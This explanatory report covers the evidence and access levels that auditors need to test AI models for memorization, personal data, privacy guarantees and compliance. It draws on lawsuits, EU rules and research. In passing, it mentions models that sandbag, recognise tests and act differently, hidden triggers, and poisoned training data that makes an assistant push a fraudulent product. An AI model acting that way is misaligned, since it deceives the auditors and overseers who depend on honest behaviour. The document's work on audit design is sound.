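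When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, its complaint included 100 examples in which GPT-4 had reproduced long passages of the newspaper's articles, typically after a prompt containing the beginning of the article. OpenAI replied that the *Times* had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had used prompts that no normal user would write.

Even if OpenAI's objection is right, it has little bearing on memorization. A passage of several hundred words that appears once in 10,000 attempts is still vastly more likely than an article the model had never seen. The objection is relevant to how often ordinary users receive the articles, but the 100 examples can't show that, because the newspaper chose them for their success. Records of real use are much better evidence. In January 2026, a federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations.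 The parties can count any regurgitated articles in them. If there are none and the conversations are a random sample, the 3/n rule would put the rate below about one conversation in 6.7 million.

Some early suits relied on weaker evidence. In 2023, the novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad cited ChatGPT's accurate summaries of their books as a sign that OpenAI had trained on them, but the model could just as well have learned what was in the books from reviews.

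### An article about dolphins

Like Company, which runs Hungarian news portals, accuses Google of training Gemini on its articles and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers. Its suit was the first case on generative AI to reach the EU Court of Justice. On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training. One reason was the lack of evidence that Google had trained the models on these articles, according to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). His opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

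Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, describes the single exchange the company used to illustrate its claim. A user asked Gemini to summarize an article from one of the company's sites about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The answer described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, holding 1,000 cubic metres of water, and mentioned critics of the project. None of this was in the article. The figures are also inconsistent, because a rectangular pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

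This exchange provides almost no evidence that the model was trained on the article. The prompt supplied the singer, the dolphins and the lake, so a model that had never seen the article could have got those right and invented the rest. The exchange is equally weak support for Google's position, reported in MLex's *Gemini chatbot does not memorize copyrighted articles, Google tells EU judges*, because a model that fails to recite one article may still be able to recite others.

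In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) presumes that Gemini used the company's articles to answer queries. The exchange alone is weak evidence of this. Google's record of the pages Gemini fetched would be far more informative than the wording of the answer.

Under Szpunar's proposed approach, an answer may infringe a publisher's rights if the chatbot got around a paywall or similar barrier to reach the article, or if the answer reuses the article's wording so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original. A publisher who claims that the chatbot makes its articles available to the public would generally have to show such reuse systematically, which a single answer can't do. The publisher could instead choose 100 articles at random, ask the chatbot about each one ten times with search on, and have someone who doesn't know the test's purpose compare the answers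 with the originals.

Szpunar also takes the provisional view that the EU's exception for text and data mining generally permits training on protected works. The Munich court had held that the exception does not cover memorized lyrics. In European cases, the decisive evidence may therefore be that a model can recite a work, not just that its developer trained on it.

### When a model counts as anonymous

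The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, does not apply to anonymous information. A developer that trained a model on personal data may therefore want to show that the model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, set out the test for anonymity in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024). For any person whose data the developer used in training, the likelihood that someone could extract that data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, even by accident. The test takes into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

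Query tests alone can't establish this, because the EDPB says an assessment should also consider direct access to the model. Direct access can reveal far more than sampling, as it did for *The Da Vinci Code*. The EDPB also says an output filter may make personal data harder to obtain by querying without affecting what someone with the weights could extract.

The words "any person" are an even greater obstacle. Suppose a tester picks 10,000 people at random from the training data, asks the model about each of them and obtains no personal data. By the 3/n rule, such queries could still extract personal data about up to 0.03% of the people in the training data, or 30,000 people if it covers 100 million. The result also doesn't cover methods the tester didn't try. The EDPB states that passing tests against widely known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only.

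A single successful extraction, however, can refute the claim that a model is anonymous. The tester has to show that the data is about an identifiable person, that it came from training, and that the method was realistic. An ordinary question is clearly realistic. A method that takes 100,000 attempts per person is more debatable, because the EDPB counts cost and time among the relevant factors and sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant".

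An authority can reject a developer's claim without extracting anything from the model. The developer has to document its measures and tests, including who tested the model, when and how thoroughly. If an authority can't confirm from this documentation that the measures were effective, it can conclude that the developer has failed to meet its duty of accountability. If a bank deploys someone else's model and the model retains personal data, the bank should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer processed that data unlawfully. Queries that return no personal data can't show where the model's data came from.

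### A person finds their address in an answer

Suppose a physiotherapist asks a chatbot who they are, and the answer includes their street and house number. They complain to a data protection authority that the model has stored their address. The authority has to consider several explanations for the answer.

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The user supplied the address | Read the full conversation, uploaded files and any notes the app keeps about the user, then repeat from an unrelated account | The address no longer appears |
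| Live search | Repeat through the API with no tools, and open any pages the app cited | The address appears only with search on |
| Inference | Ask about invented people with similar names and the same job and town | They get the same street or address |
| Invention | Repeat the question in many new conversations, and check every detail | The answers vary, or the details are wrong |
| Memorization | Do all of the above, and look for a page from before the training cutoff that gives the address | The correct address recurs without search, and only for this person |

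The investigator should first save the original answer and any cited pages, because the provider may change the product once it hears of the complaint. Prompts should not contain any part of the address.

Suppose the investigator asks for the physiotherapist's address 100 times through the API, giving only the name, job and town. The model refuses 60 times, gives wrong addresses 31 times and gives the right one nine times. The investigator then does the same for 99 invented names. No invented name produces that address more than once. The physiotherapist's name ranks first of 100, so the p-value is 0.01. The 10,000 requests would cost about $24 on GPT-6.1 Sol at its launch prices.

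The invented names show whether the model gives the same address for everyone in the town, but they don't rule out that it inferred the address from other facts about the real person. If the physiotherapist works from home, for instance, the model may have memorized the address of the practice and assumed that they live there. That would still be personal data from training, but the complaint would have to describe it as the address of the practice. A former home that they never used for work would be a better test.

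If the correct address had never appeared in the 100 attempts, the original answer might have come from a search, or the model might have memorized the address but rarely output it.

A model's answers about a person often mix true and false details. In 2025, the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that ChatGPT had called a man a convicted child murderer. The story was false, but it correctly gave the man's home town and the number and sex of his children. An investigator should therefore test the town, street and house number of an address separately, because the town may be easy to guess, but a correct house number is much harder to explain as a guess.

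An invented address can be a data protection problem even though it is not evidence that the weights contain the real one. The EDPB includes inaccurate, statistically inferred details among the personal data that someone might obtain from a model, and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. A complaint about the invented address would therefore be about accuracy rather than memorization.

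If the provider responds by blocking the address, the investigator's queries will no longer return it, even though the weights haven't changed. The authority could check whether the model still encodes the address by asking the provider to compute, from the weights, the probability the model assigns to the real house number and compare it with those for other numbers in the same street. The provider could also search its training data for the address.

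## Choosing how much access an audit needs

An authority that wants to know whether a model still encodes someone's address may have to ask the provider to search its training data or compute a probability from the weights. Researchers disagree about how often auditors should get this help. Casper and colleagues argue that query-only audits are not rigorous, while Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that query access is the only kind of access every audit needs.

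### The case against relying on queries

A model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues point out that these guesses affect the result. A developer who knows what the auditor will ask can train the model to pass without fixing the underlying flaw.

Even when queries expose a failure, they reveal little about its cause. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer. The main repair that queries suggest is training on the failed examples, which may fix only those examples.

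An auditor with the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and use those calculations to search for inputs that make the model fail. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this search on open models and trying the resulting inputs on the closed ones. The auditor can also train the model further to see whether a suppressed ability returns.

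Casper and colleagues also expect internal access to give better evidence that a problem is absent. Their example is an auditor checking whether a model panders to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to suit them. The logic is sound, but the test would rarely rule out pandering in a modern chatbot, because the chatbot almost certainly encodes what the user has just told it. Even if one classifier fails, a better one might succeed.

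In the auditing games, further training exposed a sandbagging model that prompts had missed, while tools for reading a model's internals did no better overall than queries. At present, there is therefore a stronger case for letting auditors train a model than for letting them inspect its internals.

### The case for starting with queries

Cen and Alur compare query access with access to the training data, to the training procedure, and to the model's design without its weights. The same data, procedure or design can produce many models, which may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. So an auditor who wants to find out how a hiring tool treats applicants has to test the finished tool.

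Query tests have practical advantages too. They expose few trade secrets, are inexpensive to repeat, and can cover situations that haven't yet arisen. They don't depend on a theory of how the model works, so the same tests still apply after the developer redesigns it.

Cen and Alur go too far when they write that an audit's results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. A model may recognize the test and behave differently, and a provider may send the auditor's requests to a different model. Cen and Alur do list manipulation by developers as a problem for future work.

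Their most useful idea concerns the burden of proof. Suppose g(f) measures how far a system f exceeds a legal limit, so that the system complies if g(f) ≤ 0. An auditor can start from either presumption:

- The system complies, and the auditor needs evidence that g(f) > 0.
- The system does not comply, and the provider needs evidence that g(f) ≤ 0.

A provider gains by disclosing as little as possible if an audit presumes its tool is fair, and by disclosing more if the audit presumes it is unfair. New York City's law on automated hiring tools calls for "statistically significant" bias audits but doesn't specify which presumption applies. This is a serious gap because a significance test can reject a presumption but can't confirm it. If the law presumes that a tool is fair, and it is, no amount of data will make the audit significant.

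The same choice affects the novelist, because the developer has no reason to let anyone search its data if the court presumes that it did not use the novel. If the court instead presumes use once the novelist shows that the book was in a collection the developer downloaded, a search becomes the developer's best defence.

### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept that queries alone can't answer every audit question. Cen and Alur say that query-only audits can't reveal a developer's intentions or show whether it followed good practice. But they think full access is often unnecessary, because an audit that has to work across many systems can't be tailored to each one. They also warn that broad access creates risks. Casper and colleagues think developers could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level that their own employees pose. The two sides therefore disagree about the drawbacks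 of wider access and about who should have to justify it.

The two sides also address different kinds of audit, and each is largely right about its own. The New York law concerns selection rates, which are averages that queries measure well, while Casper and colleagues worry about rare and severe failures, which queries measure badly.

Neither argument was made for the novelist's question, which is about the model's history rather than its behaviour. Cen and Alur's point that one dataset can produce many models also applies in reverse, because many datasets can produce the same answer. An auditor who wants to know what was in the training data should therefore examine it directly.

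### What each addition settles

An auditor can measure the probability of a passage that is too unlikely to appear in samples if the provider returns log-probabilities for text the auditor supplies. The provider could return only the total for each passage, which would reveal much less about the model than full lists of logits.

With a tool that searches the training data, an expert can determine whether the novel was there and in which copy. The tool has to tolerate scanning errors. If a pirated scan has one wrong word in every hundred, a sequence of 13 words will be free of errors 88% of the time, so if the expert searches for 200 sequences from across the book, about 175 should turn up. If only a handful do, and all of them appear in reviews, the data probably contains the reviews and not the book. The search has to cover every stage of training, because finding nothing means little if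 the index is incomplete.

Held-out data is text that the developer collected from the same sources as the training data but randomly left out of training. Auditors can use it to measure how often a membership test wrongly flags texts of that kind. If the test flags 50 of 1,000 held-out books, its average false-positive rate is probably between 4% and 6.5%. The rate for the novel could differ from that average.

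Earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, show when it learned something. Suppose the log-probability of a 50-token passage rises from −70 to −25 between two checkpoints, while similar passages that the developer left out of the training data barely change. The passage has become about 10¹⁹ times as probable, so the model almost certainly learned it from data used between those checkpoints. Checkpoints from before chatbot training can also show whether that training hid memorized text.

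With access to the weights, or permission to fine-tune the model, auditors can determine whether a given amount of further training restores a suppressed ability. They need to know this if thieves could steal the weights or customers can pay for fine-tuning. To assess the worst case, Brundage and colleagues recommend also testing versions without safeguards.

Internal records show what a company knew and decided. Cen and Alur describe how, from around 2017, Facebook's ranking system gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An outsider might have noticed the angry posts, but would have needed the records to learn the weighting and who knew about its effects.

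Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm that deploys an AI assistant, which starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can check its logs, the hidden instructions, the documents the assistant retrieved and the actions it took. Only the provider can check for poisoned training data, and an outside regulator may have only the answers. Some evidence, such as the exact text the model had in front of it, disappears quickly unless the firm saves it. For a bank planning ahead, good logs are probably more useful than a right to inspect the weights.

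### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can affect a model. Developers usually achieve it by capping each record's influence on every training step and adding random noise. A training procedure has this property, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set of outcomes S,

P(outcome in S with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome in S without it) + δ

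Taking "the test calls the record a member" as the outcome gives a limit on every possible membership test:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The table shows that limit at an FPR of 1%, ignoring δ, which is normally tiny.

| ε | Highest possible TPR |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 8 | No limit |

An auditor can use queries to show that such a guarantee is false. Suppose a developer claims ε = 1 and lets the auditor toss a coin for each of 1,000 test records to decide whether it goes into training. If the auditor then correctly flags 42% of the included records from the model's answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others, ε must be at least about ln(0.42/0.05), or 2.1. The developer's claim is therefore false, even after allowing for sampling error.

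But queries can't confirm the guarantee, because a stronger test might succeed where this one failed. To confirm it, an auditor needs the training code, the noise settings and evidence that the developer used them.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. Google's VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in 2025, has an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A 100,000-token novel fills about 98 such sequences. The standard bound for the whole book is the sum of their ε values, 196, which is too high to rule anything out. Pirated copies would weaken the guarantee further. Privacy also reduces quality, and Google compared VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

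### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify that someone carried out a computation correctly, without seeing the private data used in it. A provider could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights and then prove that a given answer came from those weights. This would settle whether the provider had substituted another model, whereas statistical tests can only provide evidence for or against substitution.

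In 2024, a system called zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving 10,000 answers one after another would take more than three months. An auditor could instead wait until all the answers had arrived, pick 100 at random, and request proofs of only those, which would take about a day. If the provider had diverted 5% of the requests, there would be a 0.6% chance that the sample contained none of the diverted answers.

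Proving how a developer trained a model takes far longer. Another 2024 system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image network with 10 million parameters. Commercial models are thousands of times larger and train for many thousands of steps. Newer systems may be faster, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues still listed proofs of training among methods that might be ready in early 2027 if investment began soon.

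A proof of training would also cover only the dataset that the developer had fingerprinted. Someone would still have to search that dataset for inexact copies to show that the novel wasn't in it. An easier step is for developers to fingerprint their training data and checkpoints during training and deposit the fingerprints with a third party. This stops them from secretly replacing the data once a lawsuit begins, though it doesn't prove that they used it.

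### What auditors can demand

The European Commission now has the broadest powers described here. Article 2 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since August 10, 2026, lets it demand access to a general-purpose model through an API, or to the model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The access may extend to every level that the provider's own employees have.

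The provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can have the provider switch off logging to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Article 2 doesn't list training data, but its list isn't exhaustive, and employee-level access could include training data. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission can't routinely demand everything. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine for providers at 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

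So far, the Commission is known to have used its new powers only to request information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose AI models, sent the first requests on August 24. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. There appears to be no public report of the Commission demanding access to a model under Article 2.

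The European Commission is still deciding how deep evaluations should go. Its *Call for participants* (November 2026) announces a January 2027 workshop on evaluators who would work inside a company with employee-like access. Open questions include what they should see, for how long, and when the company may redact or delay their findings.

These powers belong to the Commission, so the novelist can't use them directly. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build products on someone else's model, so they can at least complain.

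American commitments are much less specific. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the September 2026 accord between the White House and six companies as part of a self-regulatory approach. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31. The published deadlines set no minimum access for the auditors and no date for finishing their work, so a company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor who only sends queries.

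Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The value of these audits will depend on what the auditors can see, so a useful report should list the access they asked for, received and were refused.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They also give their own cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

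| Level | Typical access to the system | Duration | Estimated cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | API access to several versions, with logits, written reasoning and switchable filters | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Abilities that are hard to elicit, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some internal access, removable safeguards, samples of logs and training data | Months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
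| AAL-3, high | Weights, training data, continuous monitoring | Years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and hardware checks | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

An ordinary customer doesn't have enough access for even an AAL-1 audit, the first level. GPT-6 Astra and Claude return no log-probabilities, and customers can't switch off a provider's safety filters at will or compare several unreleased versions of a model. Query-only access can support an AAL-1 audit only if the provider adds these features and shares some internal information. Even then, the auditor has to take most of the company's statements on trust.

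Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

The levels suit broad questions about a company's safety better than narrow ones. Only AAL-3 includes full access to training data, but it also involves years of monitoring, which the novelist doesn't need. A supervised search of the training data for one book would answer the novelist's question at a small fraction of the cost.

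### What wider access costs

Copied weights can't be recalled, and training methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to limit the risk of leaks. Auditors can write tests using a mock model and send them to the provider to run on the real one. They can also work at the provider's offices, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites, or use an interface that runs their programs without letting them copy the weights. Contracts can add penalties for leaks. The EU rules require outside experts to maintain security protocols, and the Commission must consider their ties to providers over at least the previous 12 months.

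Expertise is a less obvious requirement. Developers may spend weeks or months finding good settings for further training. An auditor who receives the weights without those settings might train the model badly, fail to restore an ability and wrongly conclude that the model never had it.

Wider access can also make an auditor more dependent on the provider. Anyone can repeat a query test, but a search of the training data is only as reliable as the index the provider built. The auditor can check the index by searching for texts that the data almost certainly contains, such as old Wikipedia articles. This would expose a broken search tool, but not the removal of a single novel. Fingerprints of the data filed before the dispute and records of how the provider built the index would help.

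### Matching the question to the access

The table gives the least access that can answer each question and the strongest claim that the evidence can then support.

| Question | Least access that can answer it | Strongest claim then justified |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the product fail in our kind of use? | Text-only, with queries drawn at random from that use | After 10,000 queries with no failures, the rate is probably below 0.03% for the same use and the same version |
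| Can users get this text out? | Text-only, with control texts | This many attempts with these prompts produced it, and the controls did not come back |
| Has the model memorized this text, even if it rarely appears? | Log-probabilities for supplied text, with control texts | The text is far more probable than comparable unseen text, or it is not |
| Was this text in the training data? | Text-only if a long match or a planted string turns up, otherwise a search of the data | The developer trained on the text in some form, or this search found no copy in the listed datasets |
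| Where did the developer get its copy? | Training data and records of how the developer acquired it | The copy came from this source |
| Is the provider running the model we audited? | Text-only for a statistical comparison, or a cryptographic proof for certainty about each checked answer | We detected no change, or the checked answers came from the fingerprinted weights |
| Can further training restore a dangerous ability? | Fine-tuning access | This much training restored it, or this much did not |
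| Does the model meet its stated privacy guarantee? | Queries and randomly included records to contradict it, training code and records to confirm it | The claim is false, or the documented procedure satisfies it |
| What caused an incident in our product? | The deployer's own logs, and the provider's evidence if the logs point to the model | This component caused it, or our own components did not |
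| Did the company follow its own safety policy? | Internal records and interviews with staff | It followed the policy in the decisions we examined |
| Is the model free of hidden triggers? | No known form of access is enough | These methods found none |
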